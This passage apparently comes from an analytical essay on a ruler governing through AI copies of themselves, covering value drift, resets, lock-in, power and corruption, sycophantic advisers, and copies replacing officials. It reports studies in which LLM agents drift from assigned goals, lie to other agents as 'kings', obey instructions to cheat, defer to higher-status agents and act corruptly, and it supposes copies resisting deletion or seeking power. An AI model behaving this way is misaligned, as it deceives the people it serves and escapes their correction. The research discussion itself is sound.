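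Another possible remedy is to store an agent's commitments outside the language model and have ordinary software enforce them. Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, built a game-playing agent this way. The agent never abandoned its plan with the store, and abandoned it at every opportunity without the store. This is limited evidence for the remedy, because the agent without the store never saw the plan it was measured against and could hardly have followed it. The result also comes from only three runs per version on one game, and no version of the agent completed a level.

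### Whether a drifting agent has changed its values

In all these experiments the model stays the same, and a new session with a clean history restores the original behaviour. An agent that buys oil shares after twenty angry emails is more like an official worn down by complaints than a person who has come to care about something new. Ding and colleagues say that they measure how the model responds, not a hidden change in its character.

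Some results look more like a change of goal. Arike and colleagues asked each agent at the end of its run what goal it was pursuing, and the models that had drifted most were also the most likely to name the wrong one. GPT-4o mini named the wrong goal in a large majority of the hardest runs. But an agent can answer that question by reading its own record of trades, so a wrong answer is weak evidence of a lasting change of goal.

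When a language model only reads the ruler's words at the start of a session, the ruler's values are present only in that text, while the model's own values come from its training. If the copy's decisions stop following the text, it has lost everything that made it a copy of the ruler, even though the model has not changed. The difference between this loss and a change in the model matters less to the villages than it might seem. Starting a new session brings the ruler's values back because the model reads the text again.

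Drift might work differently in a copy trained further on the ruler's decisions, or in an emulation that learns as a brain does. These experiments tested neither. They also lasted one session, so they can't show how far a copy would drift over ten years of work.

### How long a drifting copy stays useful

A calculation can still show what matters about the speed of drift. In the basic delegation model, a copy that misses the ruler's decision by b costs the ruler b² per case, and a general rule costs σ². Now suppose that each year of experience shifts the copy's decisions by a random amount, with an average of zero and a variance of s². If each year's shift is independent of the others, their variances add up, and after t years the expected loss is

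b² + s²t

Delegation stops paying when this reaches σ², which happens at

t = (σ² − b²) / s²

With σ² = 1, b² = 0.25 and s² = 0.1 per year, the limit is 0.75 ÷ 0.1 = 7.5 years. The value of 0.1 is illustrative, because nobody has measured this rate for a copy of anyone. After 7.5 years, each new decision by a copy is worse on average than the general rule. A ruler who kept delegating to the copies would have lost all the earlier gains by year 15, when the average loss since the start reaches 1.

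If drift comes entirely from the copy's own experience, a faster copy reaches the limit sooner. A copy running 50 times faster than a person gets 7.5 years of experience in about 55 days. The ruler therefore loses less by dividing the work among many slow copies than among a few fast ones. Ten thousand copies at ordinary speed can settle the year's 999,000 petitions with a year's experience each, at an average loss of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. Two hundred copies running 50 times faster can settle the same number, but each gains 50 years' experience, and the average loss is 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75, nearly three times the loss from the general rule.

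The answer depends heavily on the assumption that shifts are random. If the copy moves in one direction by √0.1, or about 0.32 sacks, every year, its gap grows from 0.5 to 1 in only 1.6 years. Saebo and colleagues' results make a constant direction plausible. If drift instead appears early and then stops, as in the coding sessions, delegation can remain worthwhile indefinitely so long as the early shift is small. The model also assumes that the general rule never gets worse. But when a railway makes grain cheap, a rule of 20 sacks for every village becomes outdated too, and even a badly outdated copy may still be better than the rule.

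When two copies drift independently, the expected squared difference between them also grows, by 2s² a year. After one year it is 0.2, so the grants they give to two villages with identical losses typically differ by about 0.45 sacks. The ruler may think this difference is small, but the village that gets less may see it as favouritism.

### Starting again from a saved state

Shulman's 2010 proposal remedies drift with short-lived copies, which the operators restore from one tested state. At a hundred petitions a year, a copy that settles one petition gains less than four days' experience, which would add only 0.001 to its expected loss in the model.

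The operators can also choose a good moment to save the ruler's mind. Shulman suggested using an emulation's most productive state, before fatigue or boredom sets in. The ruler who turns down petitions in the late afternoon could be saved at nine in the morning, so that every copy starts work rested.

This requires deleting up to 999,000 copies a year if each handles one petition. Shulman thought the method would work only with people who accept deletion, perhaps because another copy would continue their projects. Some people might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting a night of drinking, but others would try to escape.

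Copies that start again for every petition keep nothing they learn from their work. One copy may discover that an inspector's scale gives false weights, but the next copy will trust the scale. For longer jobs, Shulman suggests letting a copy learn what it needs and then saving its new state. That state keeps the discovery about the scale, but also any suspicion the copy developed along the way, so the operators have to test the new state again.

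The copies could instead leave notes for their successors. But *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent's memory can become inaccurate when the agent repeatedly summarises it. After a few rounds, "The ruler is usually generous after floods, but wants proof when a claim is unusually large" could become "the ruler wants proof of flood claims". Regularly comparing the notes with the original record would catch this. The handovers from GPT-4o mini showed that a fresh agent may also drift if it reads a drifted agent's history, so a ruler who wants fresh copies must also control what they read.

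Choosing which copy's state to save can produce drift even if no copy changes. Shulman imagined training thousands of copies in different ways and using the best performers as templates for the next generation. If the operators measure performance by the number of petitions settled, they will favour copies that inspect villages less carefully. After ten generations the copies could be quite unlike the ruler, even though each of them was loyal and short-lived.

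Most importantly, a saved state preserves the ruler's errors. Suppose that at forty the ruler distrusts petitions in a minority language, then at fifty learns the language and drops the prejudice. Copies saved at forty still apply the old distrust to every such petition among the 999,000. A copy might lose the prejudice after reading a few hundred honest petitions, but each one is reset before it has read that many.

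In the model, resets remove the copies' share of s² and leave the ruler's. If the ruler's share is 0.02 of the total 0.1, copies from one saved state remain worth using for 37.5 years. If the ruler's share is the full 0.1, resets don't help and the limit is still 7.5 years. The ruler therefore has to keep making new saved states, and a mandate with a renewal date could force the ruler to consider whether a new one is due. Each new state brings the copies up to date with the ruler, including any ways in which the ruler has become worse.

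### Keeping the same values for a very long time

A ruler who never makes a new saved state could cause lock-in, where values or institutions cannot be changed for a very long time. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They argue that an institution with such AI and uncontested power could probably pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

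Storing the values accurately is relatively easy. If three records each have an independent 1 per cent chance of a mistake in a given entry, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 3 in 10,000, and adding more records reduces it further. But perfect storage doesn't prevent an agent from changing as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people seem to hold their values as a mixture of intuitions and habits of thought that isn't clearly separate from the rest of what they know. If AI systems are similar, learning about railways could change what a copy thinks it owes to villages.

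They suggest ways for the agents to learn without drifting. For an important or unfamiliar decision, the institution could start a completely reset mind and tell it only what it needs to know. It could also start several such minds, brief them differently and let them argue. Less experienced agents could supervise those that need long experience. The supervisors might not understand every decision, but they could stop a disastrous one. A majority vote among many agents would remove random drift.

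In the dispute over the dam that floods a village to water the palace gardens, this would mean briefing one fresh copy of the ruler from the engineers' surveys, another from the villagers' accounts and a third from the palace's. If all three would remove the dam, the order of the evidence probably doesn't explain their agreement. But a vote can't correct a prejudice in the saved state or a bias from the underlying model, because all three copies share them.

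Where such methods fail, an institution that cares enough about stability could forbid any reasoning that might change its values, or even stop philosophical and technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues hope that few would go that far, but they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

Their conclusion is about what is possible, and it assumes that people can first build AI that shares the intended values. The agents in the trading and coding experiments are far from that. A ruler who relied on them would be much more likely to get unintended change than a million years of stability.

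Rulers have tried to make their values permanent before. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god but Aten, and the old religion returned after his death. AI copies of him would not have aged and could have kept enforcing his religion. Finnveden and colleagues cite an argument by the economist Bryan Caplan that succession was by far the greatest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis suggesting that dictators would last only about four years longer on average if they did not age, because they usually lose power for other reasons first.

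A benevolent ruler might want a ban on slavery to last for ever, and some stability may be necessary to stop a later ruler from fixing worse values in place. Finnveden and colleagues find it plausible that an institution should resist every source of change except a few that it endorses, such as democratic votes and moral reflection. But resets alone undo a copy's change of mind whether it came from a good argument or from a week of angry letters.

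### Changing as the ruler would have changed

Brunet argues that a faithful copy changes over time, because the person would have changed too. In his words, the best copy "diverges from the original as the original would have diverged from itself".

Brunet compares predicting the ruler's decisions to predicting weather and climate. Forecasters can't say whether it will rain on a given day next year, but they know how often it rains in that month. Similarly, nobody can predict exactly what the ruler will decide about a petition in six months, because small events in between will affect the decision, but a copy could still get the probabilities right. If the ruler would refuse a doubtful claim three times in ten after a winter of false ones, a faithful copy that has been through the same winter should refuse it about as often. Brunet calls this climate fidelity.

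On this view, a copy can diverge from the ruler and still be faithful. A copy that spends a year in flooded villages while the ruler stays in the palace will judge differently, much as identical twins do after living apart. If the ruler would have become more generous in those villages, the copy's new generosity is faithful. Brunet distinguishes this from changes the person would never have undergone. If he is right that agents stay less cautious than people when others can undo their mistakes, resets could prevent the changes that would have kept the copy faithful.

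If seeing all the facts includes spending a year in the villages, the changed copy may even be closer than the ruler in the palace to what the ruler would decide after seeing them. But even innocent divergence leads copies to treat similar villages differently. If 10,000 copies each had a different year, the ruler would need a way to settle their disagreements. Resetting the copies would settle them, but only by discarding what each copy had learned.

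Climate fidelity is harder to check than whether two answers match, because nobody can observe all the ways the ruler might have changed. Brunet accepts that any estimate must rely on a limited number of repeated tests and a model of the person. Builders could test part of it by sending the ruler and a copy to the same villages for a month, asking both about new petitions before and after, and comparing how their answers changed. They would have to allow for the ruler's ordinary inconsistency, and the results would still reveal little about how the ruler and the copy would change over ten years.

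The ruler's own opinion of a changed copy would be a poor guide to whether the copy is still faithful. People who expect to change little may reject an accurate picture of their future selves, so a ruler of forty could mistake a faithful copy of the ruler at fifty for a faulty one. The ruler could also be right to object, because climate fidelity requires a copy to follow the ruler's likely changes for the worse as well as for the better. If years of unchallenged power would have made the ruler impatient with petitioners, a copy that meets Brunet's standard will become impatient with them too.

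## Whether secure power makes a good ruler better or worse

People disagree about whether years of unchallenged power would make a ruler impatient or kind. The case for copies depends on the answer, because it assumes that the ruler is benevolent and judges well (premise 1) and that holding power makes neither the ruler nor the copies worse (premise 4). In 2026 two writers on AI alignment, Seth Herd and the pseudonymous cousin_it, debated a similar case, in which one person controls an obedient superintelligence and has no rivals. They still disagreed after about ten rounds of revising their statements in response to each other. Herd thinks most people would become better in that position, while cousin_it expects such a ruler's subjects to fare badly.

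### Herd's argument

Herd thinks nearly everyone is basically good, meaning that they wish others well more than they wish them harm. He blames rulers' circumstances for most of the harm they have done. A king who lost his throne risked torture and death for himself and his family, so he had reason to crush anyone who might take it. Rulers also lived off other people's labour. Russian nobles would have impoverished themselves by freeing their serfs, and Herd believes the nobles treated serfs worst when facing ruin, though he says he learned about the period entirely by asking AI models. And rulers often didn't know what was happening. One Soviet party chief promised that his region could triple its meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production in later years.

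An unrivalled ruler with an honest superintelligence would have no enemies to fear and no need of anyone's labour. The ruler could learn the truth about any harvest by asking, and could make every villager rich with one order. Herd concludes that the villagers' treatment would depend only on what the ruler wanted. He expects those wants to improve over decades or centuries, because the ruler would still hear critics, would ask the AI whether they had a point, and could listen to them safely.

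He gives a 90 to 99 per cent chance that such a person's rule would turn out well or very well, and a 1 to 10 per cent chance that the person who gained control would be truly horrible. He stresses that these are guesses on a neglected question and that the early years could be rough. He would prefer that nobody yet build AI capable of seizing power, but he claims that one ruler is less dangerous than many rivals who each control such an AI.

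Herd says that secure power "purifies", meaning that it makes a person's values more consistent. A ruler who mostly wishes people well becomes more reliably kind, and one who mostly wishes them harm becomes more reliably cruel. His version of premise 4 therefore offers no protection if premise 1 is false.

The ruler's security also doesn't extend to the copies. The ruler can reset or delete any copy at any time, so a copy that valued its own survival would be in much the same position as the insecure kings Herd describes.

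### Why a safe ruler might not improve

cousin_it thinks that history points the other way, and that subjects have usually lived worse the more absolute their ruler's power was. Leopold II was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese during the same years, so his character alone can't explain the difference. cousin_it explains it by the difference in power, and Herd by the profits from Congolese rubber. Leopold had both more power over the Congolese and more to gain from them, so his case fits either explanation.

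Herd and cousin_it agree that rulers have treated people better when they needed their labour or loyalty. Herd thinks ordinary goodwill would outlast that need, and that even slight goodwill is enough when a ruler gives up nothing by being generous. cousin_it answers that a ruler with unlimited resources could create other creatures to favour instead, or could try to improve people by force, for instance by trying to "convert" gay people. Forced improvement is the more serious danger with a benevolent ruler, who may care about everyone's good and still be wrong about what it is.

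One commenter on the debate doubted that comfort improves people. People often work on their character because something in their lives is going wrong, and a ruler who can have any pleasure on request may never feel the need. The commenter took Herd to assume a small chance each day that the ruler asks the AI for help in becoming wiser, which makes the request nearly certain over centuries. But the ruler may first ask for some other change that removes any wish to become wiser. If the daily chance is p for the request for wisdom and q for the other request, and both are small, the chance that the request for wisdom comes first is about p ÷ (p + q), however long the ruler lives. With p at 1 in 10,000 and q at 1 in 1,000, it is about 9 per cent.

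The AI's own outlook would also influence the ruler. Herd expects reflection to lead most people to something close to libertarian utilitarianism, in which the ruler keeps plenty for personal projects and otherwise promotes everyone's freedom and welfare. The commenter replied that an AI could just as truthfully tell the ruler that Confucianism or Christianity would be more fulfilling. The AI's outlook may even depend on the language the ruler uses. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how far AI models help users who seek to shift power, cites work by Piedrahita and colleagues in which eight models favoured democratic leaders but became more favourable to authoritarian figures when the researchers wrote to them in Mandarin.

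Herd guesses that fewer than 1 per cent of people are sadistic towards most others, but he accepts that such people are overrepresented among the powerful. If 1 person in 100 is malevolent, and malevolent people are ten times as likely as others to gain supreme power, about 9 per cent of supreme rulers would be malevolent (10 ÷ 109), close to the top of Herd's range. If they were thirty times as likely, the figure would be 23 per cent. Nobody has measured this ratio. Herd points out that people also gain power by being trustworthy and cooperative, or at least by seeming so. The proposal for copies assumes a benevolent ruler, but somebody has to judge whether a candidate is benevolent, and a malevolent candidate has good reason to appear so.

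### Experiments with power

In an experiment, researchers decide who gets power, so they can separate its effects from the character of those who seek it. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues let leaders decide how much real money they and their followers received. Leaders could raise their own pay by cutting the group's total. In the first study, of 478 people, leaders abused their position more when they had more followers and, separately, when they had more discretion.

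The second study, of 240 people, followed leaders over time. More honest people made fewer antisocial decisions at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. A ruler's initial good character is therefore weak evidence for premise 4.

The same study found the most corruption among leaders with both high power and high testosterone. Mead et al. (2018) proposed a related explanation, that power feeds a narcissistic sense of entitlement, mostly in people with high testosterone. But *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations* found no link between testosterone in the hair of 1,002 young adults and how they treated others in money games, so a hormone test would be a poor way to choose a ruler.

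The leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' study had complete control over the payments and no rival for their position, yet power made them more selfish. This counts against Herd's view that competition causes most of the damage. It doesn't refute that view, because the leaders gained money by being selfish, whereas Herd's ruler would already have everything money could buy.

In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011), Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan used audits of Brazilian municipalities to compare mayors who could stand for re-election with mayors who could not. Those who could stand again misappropriated 27 per cent less, apparently because they had to compete for office. But a mayor in a final term isn't secure in Herd's sense, since he will soon lose the office and has a reason to take what he can while he holds it.

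In another popular method, researchers ask people to recall a time when they had power over someone, rather than giving them any, and then measure how they behave. In the first two of three preregistered studies in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, such exercises changed neither how powerful people felt nor how much they cared about their reputation. *Effects of Participant Displeasure on the Social-Psychological Study of Power* (2019) found that recalling power did not produce the expected good mood. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues offer an explanation for such failures in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*. In their four experiments, the effects of recalling power shrank or even reversed when people found the memory hard to retrieve.

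Some reviews still repeat weak results. *On power and its corrupting effects*, for example, repeats a claim that standing in a dominant pose raises testosterone and lowers cortisol, although a larger experiment failed to reproduce those effects and the original study's lead author has since disowned them.

No study has examined anything close to absolute power. Leaders in laboratory studies briefly control a few strangers' pay under rules the experimenter sets, and mayors answer to auditors and courts. If the harm grows with the amount of power, these studies understate it for a supreme ruler. If the harm comes mainly from insecurity and need, as Herd believes, the effect could reverse once power was complete, and no study of limited power could rule that out. The existing evidence still favours cousin_it's view, because it shows unaccountable power making ordinary people somewhat more selfish,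 and nobody has observed the reversal that Herd predicts.

### Judgement in situations nobody has faced

Even a ruler who stays kind may judge badly in conditions people have never experienced. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI alignment, made this point in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018). Machine-learning systems can fail on inputs unlike those they learned from, and Dai saw no reason to expect people's values to be more reliable. An AI that sincerely tried to help could give people power faster than their moral development could keep up with. It could also present them with wrong but extremely persuasive moral arguments.

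Suppose emulation becomes cheap, and a village runs 5,000 emulations of its late headman and petitions for each to receive an adult's share of relief money. The ruler has always believed that every person counts once, but formed that belief when nobody could make 5,000 people overnight. The ruler might grant the petition after talking to one of the emulations but refuse it after reading the relief accounts.

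A faithful copy has the same weakness, because it answers as the ruler would. If all 10,000 copies come from one saved state, they will tend to agree, which could make an accident of the ruler's upbringing look like a settled principle. It doesn't help for an unsure copy to ask the ruler, because the ruler's own answer is unreliable here.

Supreme power is one of these unfamiliar conditions. If a judge or a provincial governor has decided fairly for decades while others could overrule them, that record is good evidence of how they will decide under the same check, but much weaker evidence of how they will decide without it.

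### Whether a copy would correct the ruler

In Herd's account, a ruler improves by talking to an honest adviser. cousin_it doubts that a ruler would keep one, since rulers have always wanted yes-men. Herd replies that a superintelligent adviser is unlikely to flatter anyone by accident, so the ruler would have to order it to, and would remember giving the order. But he concedes that people avoid those who ask painful questions, and that this will lead some rulers to order the flattery.

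Leaders already consult chatbots. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Time passage in which Donald Trump asks Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was present, Grok answered that many would probably celebrate. Celebrations followed the capture a month later, and officials said Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious. Because this one answer was welcome as well as correct, it doesn't show whether Grok would have told him something he didn't want to hear.

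Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, worries that AI will repeat political leaders' own assumptions back to them, as Ottino and Uzzi worry it will with Zuckerberg. Bryson (2026), in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, sees no simple way to monitor whether a leader is using AI well. She argues that the more powerful someone is, the more they need to be part of a network that holds them accountable.

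The broadest experiment on flattering advice is more reassuring. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. People said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to an AI first. The AI was sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without the AI. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82 per cent expected the AI to push them apart. A more flattering version brought people together less but did not push them apart.

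Conlon and Schwardmann think that people discount the flattery they expect and keep the information. If an adviser who has inspected a village always shades the harvest estimate by 3 sacks towards the ruler's known view, a ruler who knows this can adjust for it. A copy of the ruler that has inspected the village can also correct the ruler about the harvest. But if the ruler asks whether petitions in a minority language deserve less trust, a faithful copy gives the ruler's own opinion, and the ruler cannot get a different one by adjusting the answer.

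An inaccurate copy might disagree with the ruler more usefully, since current copies lean towards what most people think. But a ruler who wanted an accurate copy would probably treat the disagreement as an error and retrain the copy.

Flattery seems to do more harm in quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people considered a conflict with help from a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. The sycophantic AI made them 28 per cent less willing to repair the conflict in hypothetical chats and 10 per cent less willing in live ones, possibly because it raised the other person's point of view less often. Conlon and Schwardmann note that the experiment doesn't show what people would have done without an AI. The result is still relevant to rulers, because a ruler's dispute with a village is more like a quarrel than an investment.

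Agreeable copies could also isolate the ruler from other people. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the effect its title describes, and a ruler affected this way may see less of the people who would object. The ruler could also defer too much to the copies. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes real users who addressed an AI as "Master" or as a divine figure. Some of them gave up their own judgement about marriage and careers. A ruler who regards a copy as a wiser version of themselves might be tempted to do the same.

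### Cheating through an agent

Ruling through agents may change what a ruler is willing to do. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people one cent for each point they reported on ten die rolls, so people could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others used one of three methods to instruct a program to report for them.

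| How people made the reports | Share who were honest | Nearest equivalent for the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls themselves | About 95% | Settling the petition personally |
| Writing a rule for each possible roll | About 75% | Listing the exact grant for each kind of case |
| Choosing examples for the program to learn from | About 50% | Choosing the past decisions that a copy learns from |
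| Setting a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% | Telling the copies to protect the treasury |

Köbis and colleagues suggest that cheating feels less bad when people don't have to state it explicitly. A ruler could train copies only on decisions from the harshest years of the archive, and thousands of villages would lose their grain without the ruler ordering a refusal. The third column is only an analogy, and the stakes in the experiment were a few cents.

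The researchers also passed written instructions to human agents and language models, in the die-roll task and in a second task about evading tax. When the instructions asked for complete dishonesty, human agents obeyed about 25 to 40 per cent of the time, even though refusing cost them money. The models, which are old by late 2026, obeyed about 60 to 95 per cent of the time. An explicit ban on the particular lie, placed after the user's instructions, reduced the models' compliance most, while general reminders about fairness had much less effect on most models.

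Rank may add to the problem, since every copy ranks below the ruler. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found that AI agents were more likely to comply with requests they should have refused when the other agent had higher status, though some of the requests were as mild as telling a dirty joke.

A faithful copy could be better here than an agent that is only obedient. Nearly everyone in the die-roll task was honest when they reported the rolls themselves, so a copy that judged as the ruler would in its place might refuse to do what the ruler was willing to order from a distance. The ruler would have to accept the refusal as a sign of fidelity, which is hard when the refusal is inconvenient.

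Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* studied a game in which everyone may lose their money unless the group pays enough into a common fund, and found that people cooperated more when they delegated. In that game, a selfish agent puts the money of the person who delegated to it at risk. The people who cheated on die rolls faced no such risk, and a ruler is similarly protected when a village goes hungry.

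### AI agents given power over others

The copies would hold power too. Two 2026 studies gave AI agents power over other agents, but neither used copies of a particular person, so they show how the underlying language models behave.

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four agents draw on a shared fund of $120 for up to 12 rounds. The remainder doubled before the next round, up to a limit of $120, and the fund collapsed if the agents left less than $12. Taking another $3 raised an agent's payoff for the round by 25 cents and cost each of the others 75 cents. When the agents were equals, five of the six models in the main comparison kept the fund going in every run.

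Borah then made one agent a king, who moved last and could take everything that remained. Only GPT-4o still kept the fund going in every run, while GPT-5, which had always succeeded before, now never did. In another version, the king could also lie to the others about the size of the fund, and did so in 108 of 115 rounds. Replacing "king" with "Agent D" made no real difference in the two models that Borah checked, so the agents were probably not just acting out stories about kings.

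Human kings in an earlier experiment took $18.16 on average. In the first round GPT-5 took $25.80, GPT-4o took $17.40 and o3 took $12.60, so some of the AI kings were no greedier than people. The comparison is rough because the people played only once and had no later rounds to save for. In runs where the fund lasted, the GPT-4o and o3 kings took little until the final round, then took a large share once they no longer needed the fund to grow. This resembles cousin_it's fear that a ruler would stop holding back after no longer needing the governed.

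Borah ran each version only five times per model. The instructions gave the king a formula for its own payoff but no reason to care about the others, whereas a copy of a benevolent ruler would at least have the ruler's concern for others to imitate.

In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) had AI agents play institutions such as a treasury and a parliament under three invented forms of government, labelled "communist", "federal" and "socialist". The "socialist" form spread authority and had agents oversee one another. A separate AI judge looked for corruption, such as abuse of authority. It found corruption in 75 per cent of GPT-5 mini's runs under the "communist" form, 42 per cent under the "federal" and 30 per cent under the "socialist". For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 10, 60 and 0 per cent, in the same order. For Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, the judge found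 corruption in every run under all three forms.

Judging by these percentages, most combinations were run only about ten times, so the exact figures are unreliable. The labels also don't describe real countries. But the same model could behave well under one arrangement and badly under another, so a copy's good record while other agents oversee it is weak evidence of how it would behave with the ruler's full authority.

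## What changes when copies replace officials and soldiers

A ruler cannot collect every tax and guard every granary alone. The officials and soldiers who do this work can refuse orders, stall, warn the victims or desert, and this limits which orders the ruler can give.

Suppose the ruler orders the seizure of a village's whole harvest, and the order passes through twenty people, from the clerk who drafts it to the carter who loads the grain. If each independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is about 88 per cent (1 − 0.9²⁰). If copies of one mind fill all twenty posts, they will tend to make the same choice, and the chance that at least one refuses could be little more than 10 per cent.

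### Three refusals in Seoul

At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The Assembly could vote to end martial law, but only if enough members got into the building. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes how several officers gave the members time. The army's helicopters needed permission from Colonel Kim Moon-sang to cross Seoul's airspace. He refused three times, starting at 22:46, because nobody would tell him clearly what the flights were for. The helicopters arrived at 23:40, about 40 minutes late, and the lawmakers called for an end to martial law at 01:02.

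Colonel Cho Sung-hyun had orders to bring the lawmakers out, but told his troops to stay on the far side of a bridge. Seven legal officers in military counterintelligence objected to seizing the election commission's servers. According to The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025), a brigade commander kept the live ammunition himself and told his troops to avoid contact with civilians.

Some of these officers were only doing their ordinary jobs carefully. Kim asked what any air controller might ask, and the lawyers applied the law on searches. A copy of Yoon in Kim's job would have known what the helicopters were for and let them through.

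Besides the officers, Yoon faced citizens and lawmakers who barricaded the entrances. The court that sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection in February 2026 did not consider his plan very sophisticated. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* reports that both he and the prosecution appealed.

A refusal can also fail. On 18 May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Group Army into Beijing against protesters. According to the indictment in Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025), he warned that such a task could make someone "a criminal in history". He told his superiors to find another commander. They dismissed him, and the troops entered Beijing without him. A military court later sentenced him to five years in prison. The Chinese leadership had more than two weeks to replace Xu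 before the killings of early June, whereas Yoon had only a few hours before the vote.

### Loyal ministers and able ones

A ruler who depends on other people may also have to employ less able ones. In *Dictators and Their Viziers*, the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model a ruler choosing a chief minister, or vizier, whom plotters may try to bribe. An able vizier is better at judging whether a plot would succeed. Suppose plotters approach the vizier every year, and the ruler is weak enough to overthrow in one year out of ten. A mediocre vizier cannot tell which year that is and faces death if the plot fails, so he always turns the plotters away. An able vizier joins them in the year when the ruler is weak, which is why insecure rulers prefer mediocre ministers.

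*Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), a Moscow Times column by one of the two economists, calls this a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often useless for precise forecasts. Zakharov's *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (2016) examines what subordinates could do elsewhere. An able minister whom the next regime would also want to employ has less reason to protect the present one.

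Whether faithful copies of a capable ruler would remove this trade-off depends on what the ruler wants. The copies would be as able as the ruler and have no separate career to protect, but they might still try to take power. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach and two colleagues are working on a model in which a dictator's right-hand man can try to become the dictator. Copies of a ruler who fought for the throne may each want it too, and they would know the ruler's habits and fears better than any vizier could. A ruler who would gladly give up the throne could trust copies more, but such people seldom win a throne by fighting for it.

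### How many supporters a ruler needs

*Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) sets out selectorate theory, which explains how leaders treat the public by how many supporters they need to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone with a chance of becoming one of those supporters, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs. In a democracy the winning coalition may be nearly half the voters, while in Saddam Hussein's Iraq it was the Republican Guard and his close kinsmen.

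Suppose a ruler of a million people has a million sacks of grain to spend, and spending them on roads would be worth three sacks to each person. If the ruler depends on 100 generals, each could get 10,000 sacks, so they will desert a ruler who builds roads and back a rival who promises to pay them. If the ruler depends on 500,000 voters, each could get only two sacks, so they would rather have the roads.

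A large selectorate makes a small coalition more loyal. If thousands of others could replace a general, he is unlikely to keep his privileges under a new ruler, so he puts up with bad policy. The theory's originators use it to explain Leopold II's rule of the Congo, which depended only on a small armed force. In Belgium, he was a constitutional king who had to govern with an elected parliament.

The statistical support for the theory is weaker than it first appeared. Its originators measured coalition size with parts of a standard democracy score, and in later tests they credited coalition size with effects that it shared with democracy in general. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2006) controlled for democracy properly, and most of the important findings disappeared. The result for government spending reversed, so that larger coalitions went with lower spending.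 *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2023) supports the theory again. It finds that leaders provide fewer public goods and freedoms the longer they hold power, though coalition size has a larger effect. However, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita helped create the theory, and courts and a free press may still matter more than the number of supporters.

If copies run the army and the treasury, the winning coalition, meaning the people whose support the ruler needs to stay in power, shrinks almost to nothing. The ruler no longer has to pay the generals or build roads to please voters. Herd, who thinks secure power improves most people, would expect the ruler to build the roads anyway, while cousin_it would expect the villages to end up worse off. Selectorate theory can't be used to settle this disagreement, because it explains what leaders do to stay in office, and this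 ruler would stay in office with or without the roads.

### One mind in every uniform

Shulman imagined staffing an army, police force and bureaucracy with copies made from one saved state. These institutions could enforce either a liberal constitution or a tyranny. With perhaps one copy for each resident, they could watch people closely enough to stop anyone from developing weapons of mass destruction.

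Colonel Kim's case illustrates the liberal version. In Seoul, much depended on which officer was on duty. If copies of Kim had controlled every airbase, they would all have asked the purpose of the flights, and a president could not have found a more compliant colonel at another base. Copies of an officer who trusted the president completely would all have let the helicopters through. Human forces usually contain both kinds of people, so they seldom behave as well or as badly as a uniform force could.

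Whether the copies protect the constitution depends on who chooses their saved state and who can replace it. If the ruler can replace it at will, the copies do so only while the ruler wants them to. The ruler could give up that power, but the copies would then enforce the constitution against the ruler as well as on the ruler's behalf.

Armies of copies might also be more willing to go to war. Shulman imagines a state that could destroy its rival in a surprise attack but would lose 90 per cent of its own inhabitants in the retaliation. Copies that accept deletion as routine might not see this as the disaster ordinary people would, since new copies could soon run on replacement hardware. Human inhabitants would be harder to replace, but they would no longer make up the army, so they could not stop the war by refusing to fight.

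### A thousand judges and one opinion

Suppose a village can appeal against its grant to a panel of a thousand copies, and the panel awards the average of their separate estimates. Each copy's estimate is typically off by 2 sacks, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If their errors were independent, they would nearly cancel out, and the panel's award would typically be off by only 0.06 sacks.

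Copies of one mind tend to make the same errors. Let v be the variance of each judge's error and ρ the correlation between any two judges' errors. The average of n judges then has an error variance of

v × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

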